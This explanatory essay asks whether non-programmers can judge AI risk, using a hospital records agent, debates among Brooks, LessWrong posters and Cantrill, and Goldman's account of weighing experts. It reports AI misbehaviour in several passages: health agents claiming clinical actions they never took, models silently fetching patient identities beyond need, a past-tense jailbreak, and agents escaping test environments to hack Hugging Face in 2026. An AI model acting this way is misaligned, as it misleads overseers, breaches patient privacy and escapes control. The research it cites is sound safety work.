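# Whether non-programmers can judge AI risk, and what AI developers overlook

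## What judging AI risk involves, and who does it

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, sorts the risks into malicious use (a fraudster writing scams with a chatbot), malfunctions (a system that gives false information or escapes human control) and systemic effects, such as disruption of the labour market. People disagree about how large these risks are and who is qualified to judge them. Many people who build software think outsiders don't understand the technology well enough, while many outsiders think builders are badly placed to see the dangers of their own products. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, likens relying on AI engineers to predict the effects of AI to relying on a master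 press mechanic of Gutenberg's time to predict the effects of printing. A sceptical reader asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had foreseen better than the inventors, was offered the internet and nuclear weapons, and had "trouble believing it".

Splitting the judgement of AI risk into parts makes it easier to see who knows what. Both camps tend to treat that judgement as one skill, which a person either has or lacks.

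### Four questions about one hospital

Someone who calls an AI system too dangerous, or safe enough, has answered four questions, perhaps without noticing: what the system can do, how it could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is acceptable. Professional risk managers divide the work similarly. According to Bengio and colleagues, risk managers identify risks, estimate how large they are, and compare them with a criterion for what is tolerable.

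A hospital might connect an AI agent to its patient records. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can also act by using software tools, and it selects which ones to use and when. The hospital's tools might look up a laboratory result, order a drug or edit a patient's chart.

Testing shows what such an agent can do. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested health agents that deal with patients directly, and their pass rates for clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%. The better agents caught dangers specific to the patient. For example, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, declined a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Some agents, however, reported clinical actions they had never carried out. A test like this needs programmers to build it and someone who knows that beta-blockers can narrow an asthmatic's airways to mark it. So even the question of capability,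 which sounds the most technical, is only partly about computing.

The routes to harm run through the hospital as much as through the software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists several: the record lacks a vital sign, the patients differ from those in the training data, the agent pursues throughput at the expense of safety. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe one that few people would think of at a desk. Their agent, Hyperscribe, listens to consultations and turns them into chart entries. One clinician reported a nearly perfect note in which the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as those of the patient, his daughter. Others caught it filing a doctor's personal anecdote as the patient's history. The engineers traced the mix-up between father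 and daughter to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition provider. Spotting the fault took somebody who knew the patient's story, and mending it took engineers. (Shah works for Canvas Medical, the vendor, so the happy account of the repairs deserves some caution. The faults are less suspect, since the company had no reason to invent them.)

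Some of what a model does leaves no trace in anything a doctor reads. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five language models clinical tasks and a tool that returned patients' identities, looking mainly at tasks that a model could complete without knowing who the patient was. Each synthetic record held a "canary", a planted string that could be detected if the model repeated it in an answer. Over 374,000 trials, they compared the models' tool calls with their final answers to count cases of "silent access", in which a model fetched an identity but left no sign of it in the answer. Three of the five models fetched identities needlessly at every level of restriction. GPT-5.5 did so only at the two loosest levels, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' fetches were silent, so a doctor who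 checked every answer would have missed them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) is motivated by the same concern, that an agent's errors in handling records may not show in its final response. Programmers have an advantage here because they know that tool calls leave logs and would think to read them.

How often the agent fetches identities needlessly depends heavily on circumstances. With some restriction in force, the three models used the identity tool in 0.3–1.3% of trials when the user simply set the task, and in 43–76% when the user added an unsupported claim that the workflow had approval. A hospital that wants an overall rate must therefore know how often its staff make such claims. Suppose the two rates are 1% and 60%. If one request in a thousand includes such a claim, the agent will fetch identities needlessly in about 1.1% of requests. If one in ten does,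 the figure is 6.9%. People who test models can measure the two rates, but if anyone can estimate how often staff make these claims, it is people who know how staff on a busy ward use their computers.

Test results can also make a system look better than it is. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Catastrophes without precedent have no past rate to measure, so people rely on forecasts. Nobody can check the calibration of those forecasts (how well people's confidence matches how often they turn out right) until the outcomes are known.

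Even if everyone agrees on 1.1%, whether the hospital should accept it depends partly on what the agent is for. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, argues that evaluation should fit the agent's degree of autonomy and the consequences of error. An error rate that is tolerable in drafts for a doctor to check may be intolerable in drug orders. The decision also depends on what the hospital owes its patients, which American law does not settle. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally limits the use of health information to the "minimum necessary", but the standard exempts treatment, and hospitals apply it by job role instead of request by request. Lee and colleagues present their stricter criterion as one an institution may choose to impose.

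The choice involves a trade-off, because under the second-strictest policy Claude Opus 4.8 left out 15.4% of the identity look-ups its tasks required. A patient may or may not prefer an unnecessary look at her name to a missed look-up, and programming skill gives nobody a better claim to decide for her. Engineers do know what reducing the risk would take, which bears on whether to accept it. When Lee and colleagues put a check in front of one model's tool calls, silent access fell from 3.7% to almost nothing, though the check had the advantage of using the researchers' own criterion for which tasks needed identities. Accepting a risk is harder to justify when a check that takes little effort would remove it. In practice, the developer makes the first decision about acceptable risk by releasing the model, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating such decisions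 beforehand.

### Why the source code does not reveal the behaviour

Programmers can tell what ordinary software will do by reading its source code, the text that programmers write, but they can't tell what a language model will do this way. If a records system hides patients' names from the billing office, some line of its source code makes it do so.

They are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, and every connection between units has a strength, a number known as its weight. Text goes in as numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of the connections, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. In a language model the last layer yields a probability for each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions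 are worthless. During training the computer compares each prediction with the word that actually followed in the training text, computes the size of the error, or "loss" (L), and shifts every weight (w) slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then adjust the weights again in a stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Finally, they add the tools, filters and instructions that turn the model into a product.

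A neural network's source code specifies its layout and the rule for updating it, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Training the same code on medical records and on Romantic poetry will produce quite different systems. Reading the weights does not help much either, since there are billions or trillions of them and no single one means anything by itself. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of networks, often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the field's methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. No one would guess some of the failures from reading the code. For example, researchers have got past models' safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

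In one hospital study, Lee and colleagues offered the same kind of tool to five models. Under the loosest policy, one model used it needlessly in 96.9% of trials and another never did, though the comparison is rough because settings differed somewhat between models. In another, Shah and colleagues scored seven versions of Hyperscribe against criteria from 20 clinicians, who spent 919 hours on the work. The median score stayed at about 84% through three rounds of the team's own changes to prompts and structure, then rose to about 95% when the team moved to newer underlying models.

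Programming skill still helps in judging AI risk. A programmer can read the code around the model and see which tools it has, what the logs record, and whether anything would stop a bad decision from reaching the patient's chart. One remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to change this code so that the agent doesn't get the identity tool for tasks that never need identities. But programmers, like everybody else, find out what the model will do with its tools mostly by running it.

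### Programmers, developers, specialists and laypeople

A programmer can write and debug software, whether or not it involves AI. An AI developer builds, trains or adapts AI systems, usually for an organisation that releases them. An AI researcher publishes technical research on AI, inside or outside a company. A specialist knows the field in which the harm would occur, such as a doctor or privacy officer in the hospital's case, or a virologist or fraud investigator in others. A layperson has no professional training in the technical field at issue, so a cardiologist can be a specialist when the harm is medical and still be a layperson about neural networks.

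The groups overlap, and being able to program does not guarantee knowing how AI systems behave. A web programmer may know no more about that than the cardiologist. Jamie B, a former machine-learning engineer who moved towards AI governance, thinks that policy work calls for knowing how companies train, test and deploy their models, and that an online course in machine learning does not teach it. (Whether people can master a field's talk without being able to do its work is a dispute of its own.)

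People also confuse being unable to program with not working for the developer. A computer science professor may never see a company's internal test results, while the company's lawyer may have read them despite being unable to program. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal evaluations. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a gap between developers and everyone else, including expert programmers. They also describe a difference in incentives, since a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

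When an outsider finds a fault that a company missed, it may be because of their independence or medical training, in which case the finding is little evidence about people who cannot code. Much of the evidence about outsiders is ambiguous in this way. The clinicians who tested Hyperscribe, for example, contributed medical knowledge that would have been just as useful if they had all been programmers too.

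Writing code separates programmers from non-programmers less than it used to. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers there now direct the work and review the result, and one employee had written no code for about five months. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, as The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. People who have never programmed can now get working software by describing what they want. Understanding code when it fails may still separate the two groups. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The largest decisions about risk have never depended on coding.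 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy the company's systems.

### When an error counts as a blind spot

Outsiders often accuse developers of having blind spots, and developers accuse outsiders of the same. An error is a blind spot if a group makes it repeatedly without noticing, while people in other positions do notice it. An error that is not repeated is a slip. If the group knows about the error and carries on anyway, because of a deadline or a sales target, that is negligence or a deliberate trade-off, and pointing the error out will not fix it. If nobody notices the error, it is shared ignorance. For example, developers have difficulty predicting what a newly trained model will do, but this is not a blind spot, because they admit it and outsiders cannot make the prediction either.

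The error that put the father's illness in the daughter's chart only partly meets the conditions. Clinicians saw the error, and it recurred. Of the 107 pieces of feedback that Shah and colleagues analysed, 8 concerned confusion over who was speaking. The engineers seem to have learned of it from the clinicians, and they then fixed it. But this is one team and one product. It would be better evidence of a blind spot among AI developers in general if other teams had made the same mistake without noticing.

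The same test applies to laypeople's errors. Jamie B complains about non-technical people who invoke "watermarking", which means tagging a model's output to prove that AI produced it, but can't say what methods exist or how reliable they are. If Jamie B is right, engineers can see an error that the people making it cannot. Jamie B gives only an impression, not a count, of how often this happens.

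## Arguments over whether judging AI risk requires programming

A person can find out which watermarking methods exist, and how reliable they are, without learning to program. Some programmers think judging AI risk takes more than this. In the spring of 2014, readers of LessWrong argued about it in the comments under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post on the danger of letting a powerful AI design possible futures for people to choose from. One asked what a person needs to grasp the truth about AI risks. Another answered that being able to program was "definitely necessary" but probably not enough.

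### What programming is supposed to teach

The commenter argued that programming trains people to think clearly because it exposes their confusion within minutes, not that programmers know more about AI. For example, a programmer removing duplicate patient records for a hospital has to decide when two records belong to the same patient. If the rule is "same name and date of birth", the program will soon merge the records of two different John Smiths. By contrast, someone who writes essays about whether AI will stay "under control" can use the phrase in two senses for years without anyone objecting.

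Another participant called the lesson "reductionist humility": a machine contains no magic or malice, so when it goes wrong, the fault is in your instructions or your understanding of how it works. The lesson is relevant to AI risk because many arguments about dangerous AI concern a system that does what its makers specified instead of what they wanted. In the siren worlds thought experiment, people inspect futures that an AI offers them and pick the one that looks best. This search will tend to select a world that passes inspection very well, with any horrors hidden where nobody looks. Programmers who have seen a broken program pass all its tests will easily accept this. But the post also explains the point using Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it, and Charles Goodhart was an economist writing about monetary policy.

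Other readers thought the commenter had made a "high priesthood" claim. One of them pointed out that programming had been widespread for only about thirty years, so any skill that it alone teaches must have been very rare before then. The best candidate for such a skill was reductionist humility, which the objector thought sounded a lot like responsibility. Other activities also give quick, unforgiving feedback. A joiner knows within the hour whether a joint fits, and one participant had got the same effect from Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs. The person who had described reductionist humility conceded that research physicists and other engineers probably have it too, and instead made the smaller claim that programming is the fastest and easiest way to learn it. That claim is believable, but it does not make programming necessary for judging AI risk.

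Even the smaller claim assumes that habits learned from debugging carry over to other subjects. Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, pooled 105 studies of whether they do. Students who had learned to program scored an average of 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who had not on tasks unlike programming, such as mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of the students who had not learned to program still outscored the average student who had. The advantage was smaller when the comparison group had taken another course instead of none. A career spent debugging may have a larger effect than a term of lessons, though people who stay in programming may have had those habits before they started.

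This argument applies poorly to AI risk. Debugging improves people's thinking because their wrong ideas produce visible errors, but someone who is wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe gets no such feedback, or gets it too late. One reader in the thread added that chance and outside forces matter in almost everything, so habits learned in programming, where every fault has a cause you can find, may serve people badly elsewhere.

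The reader who had asked about prerequisites could write simple programs and was still unconvinced. Someone whose lack of education makes them wrong about AI risk must be wrong about something specific, and this reader expected better-educated people to say what it was. That seems right, because a credential adds nothing if a programmer can identify the mistake, and it shouldn't replace an argument if the programmer can't.

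In that discussion, people who took the danger seriously used the requirement against sceptics. A trained computer scientist reported checking the claims of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and finding them basically correct. A sceptic asked whether all the other trained computer scientists were too dumb or too lazy to see it. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, has used much the same requirement to reach the opposite conclusion.

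### Knowing how hard it is

In July 2017 Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk that civilisation faces. Brooks responded two days later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he said that people who give such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", while those who do work in it know how hard it is to make a product that works. The AI researcher Seymour Papert had made a similar complaint about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus half a century earlier. Brooks's requirement is stricter than the LessWrong one, since most programmers do not work in AI either.

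Brooks explained the reasoning a year later in EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). When a person does one thing well, we assume they can do related things. For example, we expect someone who can caption a photograph "people playing frisbee in the park" to know how big a frisbee is and whether a six-month-old could play. When newspapers reported in 2014 that Google had a system that wrote such captions, readers assumed it had the rest of a human captioner's knowledge, but it had none of it. Brooks calls this mistaking performance for competence, and thinks people who have built AI systems are less prone to it.

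Today's chatbots easily answer questions about frisbees, so the example is dated, though the same mistake is still possible. Anyone who judged the health agents only by the dangerous prescription they caught would not expect them to report clinical actions they had never carried out. But the warning takes only a paragraph to explain, and a reader who has never programmed can apply it.

Brooks also argues that people who don't understand how a technology works can't know its limits. If Isaac Newton were brought back to life and given an iPhone, he would see it play films and music and multiply enormous numbers. Without knowing how it works, he couldn't tell what it can't do, and might reasonably ask it to turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks that people who fear superintelligence are in Newton's position. Whatever limit an engineer proposes, they reply that the AI will be clever enough to get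 round it, and nobody can refute that. This is a fair complaint about some arguments. But the limit Brooks gives as an example is that the phone goes dead after a few hours, and Newton would have discovered that the same day. People learn a good deal about what a device can't do by using it, and the builders of language models depend heavily on this themselves.

People who work in AI know what has been hard, but by Brooks's own account this did not tell them which obstacle they would overcome next. Brooks, who had worked in AI for forty years, compared the field to people building ladders while onlookers announced that they were getting closer to the moon. Asked why researchers had not foreseen deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the basis of today's language models), he said that the 1980s had produced perhaps a hundred ideas of that sort and that nobody could tell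 which one would take off.

The remark's accuracy is also disputed. On the podcast Brooks said that "none of these people who worry about this" had done any work in AI. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host himself, replied in the comments with a list of people who worry about it and had worked in AI, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook. Brooks had just been talking about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk, and may have meant only people like them. If so, the remark is closer to the truth but is a weaker objection, because Russell gives a similar warning and has worked in AI. Brooks would still have to explain what is wrong with the warning itself.

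The same comments show how easily the requirement can change. A software developer dismissed Musk as neither a programmer nor a mathematician. Another listener replied that Musk had sold a program at the age of twelve and had mainly worked as a programmer at the first company he founded. The developer then said the relevant qualification was having studied theoretical computer science. Later the developer cited a survey of AI researchers in which over 90% supposedly rated work on AI safety as less valuable than other problems in the field. Another reader checked the table and found 63%, and the developer cheerfully admitted the mistake. One mistake proves nothing about developers in general, but judging AI risk also involves reading surveys correctly, and programming experience did not prevent this error.

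### Discussing a field without working in it

Brooks assumes that people who have not done the work are bound to miss something. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) that a person can know a great deal about a field without doing its work, after spending long enough in conversation with those who do. They distinguish contributory expertise, the skill needed to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Collins had acquired interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions.

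They tested for it with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from some group puts written questions to two hidden people, one from the same group and one pretending to be, and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people did well at passing for people with normal colour vision, having listened to talk about colour all their lives. People with normal vision did badly at passing for colour-blind, since few have spent much time listening to colour-blind people. In a version published in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven questions about the physics, and nine physicists from the field compared the answers. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

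The experiment was small, with one sociologist and seven questions, but it shows that outsiders who cannot do the work do not always give themselves away in their answers. It is weaker evidence that Collins would have made good decisions about gravitational-wave research. Chatbots can also discuss gravitational waves fluently, but few people would trust them to make such decisions on that basis.

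Interactional expertise is also hard to acquire. Collins and Evans rank it well above what a person gets from reading a field's journals, because a reader who never talks to practitioners cannot tell which papers practitioners no longer believe. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, questioned the safety of the HIV drug AZT based on scientific literature available online. The papers were real, but specialists had already evaluated and discounted them. Someone who has read a dozen alarming papers about AI, or a dozen reassuring ones, may likewise not know whether specialists still believe them.

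The distinction is more useful when applied to the four questions about the hospital's records agent. Finding out what the agent can do takes contributory expertise in AI, because somebody must build the test, plant the canaries and read the logs of tool calls. The manager who receives the results needs only a modest amount of interactional expertise, enough to ask, for instance, whether the test instructions resembled the hospital's own and whether the testers checked the logs as well as the answers.

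The contributory expertise needed to identify routes to harm is mostly clinical. A doctor who has talked at length with engineers is more likely to consider that a model might look up a patient's name and never mention it, but the doctor does not need to be able to build a model. Estimating how likely the harm is means combining rates that testers can measure with rates that ward staff know, so it takes someone who can talk to both groups. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it is hard to say what would count as contributory expertise, because no one has a record of estimating such things successfully. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable requires understanding the options well enough to know the downsides of each.

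Judging AI risk therefore needs programmers, but most of the individual judgements only need people who can talk to programmers. In an imitation game, the judges are practitioners, and a candidate passes by sounding like them. An outsider who spends years learning to sound like an AI developer may also start to overlook the same things developers do.

### One link in a chain

The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, argues that if people should not judge what they have not worked on, the same rule limits AI experts. Catastrophes result from long chains of causes across several fields, and understanding one link does not mean understanding the whole chain. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists in many subjects to investigate an accident, because failures in one part of a system set off failures in others. Cantrill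 wants to hear from people who know how to synthesise viruses about the fear that AI will help to create a new pathogen, and from people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons about the fear of nuclear war. The essay's cautionary example is the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted in 2016 that radiologists would soon be redundant.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when people who are competent in one field pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well (*Epistemic Trespassing*, 2019). For example, Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Trespassers often don't notice that they are trespassing, because they lack the knowledge that would expose their mistakes. One defence is that their skills transfer, so that a good enough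 chemist can reason about medicine. The LessWrong commenter needed the same defence, which the evidence on transfer only partly supports.

Brooks spoke outside his own field in the same interview in which he faulted others for having no experience of AI. While discussing how much society depends on GPS, he imagined a group blowing up one satellite and the debris destroying the rest. In the comments on EconTalk, one listener objected that Brooks was "a computer guy, definitely not a physics guy" and that basic physics refuted the idea. Another thought that Brooks had in mind the Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction of collisions in orbit that some scientists take seriously. Brooks's forty years of building robots do not settle who is right.

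Ballantyne also points out that some questions belong to several fields, so anyone who answers them alone has to trespass. AI risk is plainly one of these questions. Ballantyne suggests working with people from the other fields or being less sure of oneself. The idea of trespassing is harder to apply to AI risk, though, because it assumes that someone else has the relevant expertise. The accident investigators whom Cantrill admires have thousands of crashes to learn from, while no one has investigated a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine.

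As an example of how to do better, Cantrill recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. They took three ways humanity might conceivably die out (nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate climate disruption) and asked what an AI would have to be able to do to cause each one. They spoke to eleven RAND colleagues: six experts on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They wrote that they "intentionally did not engage AI experts" because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI's capabilities would develop.

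This is a sensible way to study the physical links of the chain. It produces statements of the form "to do this, an AI would need to be able to do that". Whether any AI will be able to do it is a separate matter, and it is the one on which people disagree most. In symbols:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe given C)

Here C means that an AI with the necessary capabilities exists and that it, or somebody using it, tries to cause the catastrophe. The formula leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that virologists put the second factor at 1 in 100. If the chance of C is 1 in 1,000, the combined risk is 1 in 100,000. If the chance of C is 9 in 10, the combined risk is 9 in 1,000, which is 900 times as high. Their estimate is the same in both cases, and they have no special knowledge of which one we are in.

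The links also depend on each other. A virologist who says that making a pathogen takes years of hands-on skill is probably assuming human limits on how fast people learn and how many experiments they can plan. A much more capable AI might coach an amateur through the procedure or find an easier one, so how far the virologist's claim holds depends on what the AI can do. AI experts can therefore help assess the biological link, and virologists can tell them what goes wrong in laboratories.

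Vermeer and colleagues at RAND were open about what they had left out. They thought extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, but they could not rule it out. Cantrill says their work deserves "considerably more weight" than the apocalyptic forecasts coming from AI companies. But those forecasts are largely about what AI will become able to do, which Vermeer and colleagues deliberately did not predict, so the two can't be weighed against each other in this way.

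Cantrill's treatment of an incident from July 2026 has a similar gap. An OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cantrill writes that cybersecurity experts would be quick to point out that the escape depended on a "pedestrian failure of containment". That is useful to know, but people make such mistakes all the time, so it matters a good deal what the system does after one, and that is a question for someone who knows how such systems behave.

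AI experts still cannot judge every step of an argument about AI risk on their own. Cantrill is right that a forecast of catastrophe by pathogen is partly a claim about biology, and that being eminent in machine learning does not make a person better at judging such claims.

### Who gets the seats

Some critics think that governments have consulted too many technologists about AI. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, reviewed the bodies that advise the US government on AI. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. When Congress set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI research, it required the twelve leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report included detailed plans for running the service, but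 only two paragraphs on the problem it was supposed to solve. Whether the cost of computing shuts out everybody except the big companies was that problem, and it is a question for economists. Mittelsteadt concludes that the engineers did what engineers do best and designed a product.

Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist, so the criticism comes from someone in the field. The example is good up to a point, but Mittelsteadt also says that, according to market research, computing costs are mostly no great barrier. That can hardly be true of the largest language models, which take tens of thousands of specialised chips to train. The task force may have been right about the problem but did too little to demonstrate it.

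The figure of 22 out of 26 also mixes technical expertise with ties to the industry. A Silicon Valley executive may not be able to program, and an academic computer scientist may have no stake in any AI company. Appointing economists, doctors and lawyers would address the worry about narrow knowledge. But if the worry is that the industry is advising on its own regulation, an economist paid by an AI company would be no improvement, while an independent programmer might be.

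There were reasons for the deference. In one survey, half of US government agencies said that earlier attempts to introduce AI had failed for lack of expertise, and the federal health-insurance website, Healthcare.gov, failed badly at its launch in 2013. Mittelsteadt wants more technical staff in government but objects to giving them all the top posts. Ted Lieu, a congressman with a degree in computer science, proposed a new agency with "tech-savvy personnel", arguing that legislators don't know enough to write the rules themselves. His argument works only for purely technical rules, and some of the rules have to set how much risk the public should accept.

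### What technical skill cannot settle

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, professors at the University of Edinburgh, made this objection in 2023, when the British government was recruiting AI researchers for its safety taskforce. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they asked which technical experts could judge whether a harm to you is "significant", and who decides that a system is "low risk", and for whom. The government wanted AI to stay in line with "our values and intentions", but people don't learn whose values those should be from training in machine learning.

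Vallor and Luger mix this with a different argument about ignorance. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, did not make sure the devices worked on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic they missed dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. These are good reasons to bring in people who know about bodies. They don't show that the engineers had the wrong values, since an engineer who cared equally about everyone could have made the same mistakes out of ignorance, and a specialist could have corrected them with data.

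The argument from values is that people can still disagree once they all have the same data. Two people may agree that a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and that it will probably speed up the search for new medicines. One has a dying child and wants the model released, and the other does not. Neither has made an error that a programmer could find. The point that everyone has a say on values helps less when people disagree mainly about the probability. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in a million disagree mostly about facts.

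Even where values decide the matter, people need true beliefs to apply them well. Suppose that 100 people in each of two towns apply for a loan, and that 80 of them would repay it in one town and 50 in the other. A bank uses an AI model that approves 90% of those who would repay and turns away everyone who would not. It makes 72 loans in the first town and 45 in the second. Some people will call this fair because good borrowers have the same chance in both towns. Others will want the same number of loans in each town. The bank could satisfy both groups only by also lending to 27 people in the second town who would not repay. Programmers have no special authority over which kind of fairness is better, and may not even notice that they chose one when they set up the model. But citizens who demand both kinds might well change their minds if they knew about the 27 bad loans.

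The same could happen at the hospital. A panel of patients might vote for tight restrictions on the records agent because they value their privacy and assume that the restrictions won't affect its work. But one of the models, when tightly restricted, skipped some of the look-ups that its tasks required. Some of the patients, but not all, would change their vote if they heard how often this happened. They can understand the figure without knowing how to program, but they can't produce it themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who did.

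## How a non-expert can choose between experts who disagree

Expert advice is harder to use when experts disagree, as leading AI researchers do about the risk of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called such fears ridiculous in 2023. Most people can't settle this by checking the reasoning, because they would need to be experts themselves.

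In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. The philosopher John Hardwig had described such trust as necessarily blind, but Goldman was more hopeful. He compared the novice to a juror, who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five things a novice can look at when judging experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record.

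### Following an argument from outside

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check whether it is true, and esoteric if the novice can't. Arguments about AI catastrophe contain both kinds. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI announced it. But a novice can't tell whether further training would make such behaviour rarer or only better hidden, so claims about that are esoteric.

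A novice can still watch how two experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted in return, that expert probably knows more. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can also give. In the AI dispute, someone who can always suppose a cleverer AI, as Brooks complained, never runs out of rebuttals, and a novice who counts them will mistake that for knowledge. A sceptic who dismisses every new ability as a trick never runs out of rebuttals either.

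Novices can learn more from an exchange between experts by looking for what they disagree about. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), five researchers at the University of Washington discussed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Franziska Roesner was somewhat alarmed that companies were running complex systems without standard safeguards, but not by the idea of a runaway AI. Noah Smith said the risk depended on the agents' access, permissions and safeguards. Ryan Calo, a law professor, was suspicious of the timing of the announcements but still found the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah half agreed with critics who say AI companies are creating a scare to distract people from other harms, but he thought the security problems were real and possibly more devastating. A reader can conclude that agents need tighter controls without deciding who is right about extinction.

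### Three experts or one

When experts disagree, it is tempting to count how many are on each side. Goldman used probability theory to show that the extra people may count for nothing. Let H be a claim, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe", and let X be an expert who believes it. How far X's opinion should move a novice depends on this ratio:

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false)

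Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would believe a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert's belief then multiplies the odds of the claim by 60/20 = 3. A novice who started at odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) should move to 3 to 9 (25%). If three such experts came to believe the claim independently, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 9 (75%). If the other two copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 9.

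When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply the odds again by:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. It doesn't change them either if Y adopts X's opinion 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Most experts are probably somewhere between copying and independence. If Y would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a third expert adds as much as Y, the three together multiply the odds by 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, which raises the novice's 10% to about 43%.

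A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Ten people who repeat one source together multiply the odds by 3, while two independent sceptics who each divide the odds by 3 together divide them by 9. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, thinks that followers sometimes do add evidence and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers plausibly add evidence at least when they are able people who choose carefully whom to follow. A large following is then some evidence that the person they follow is worth listening to, even if none of them has checked this particular claim.

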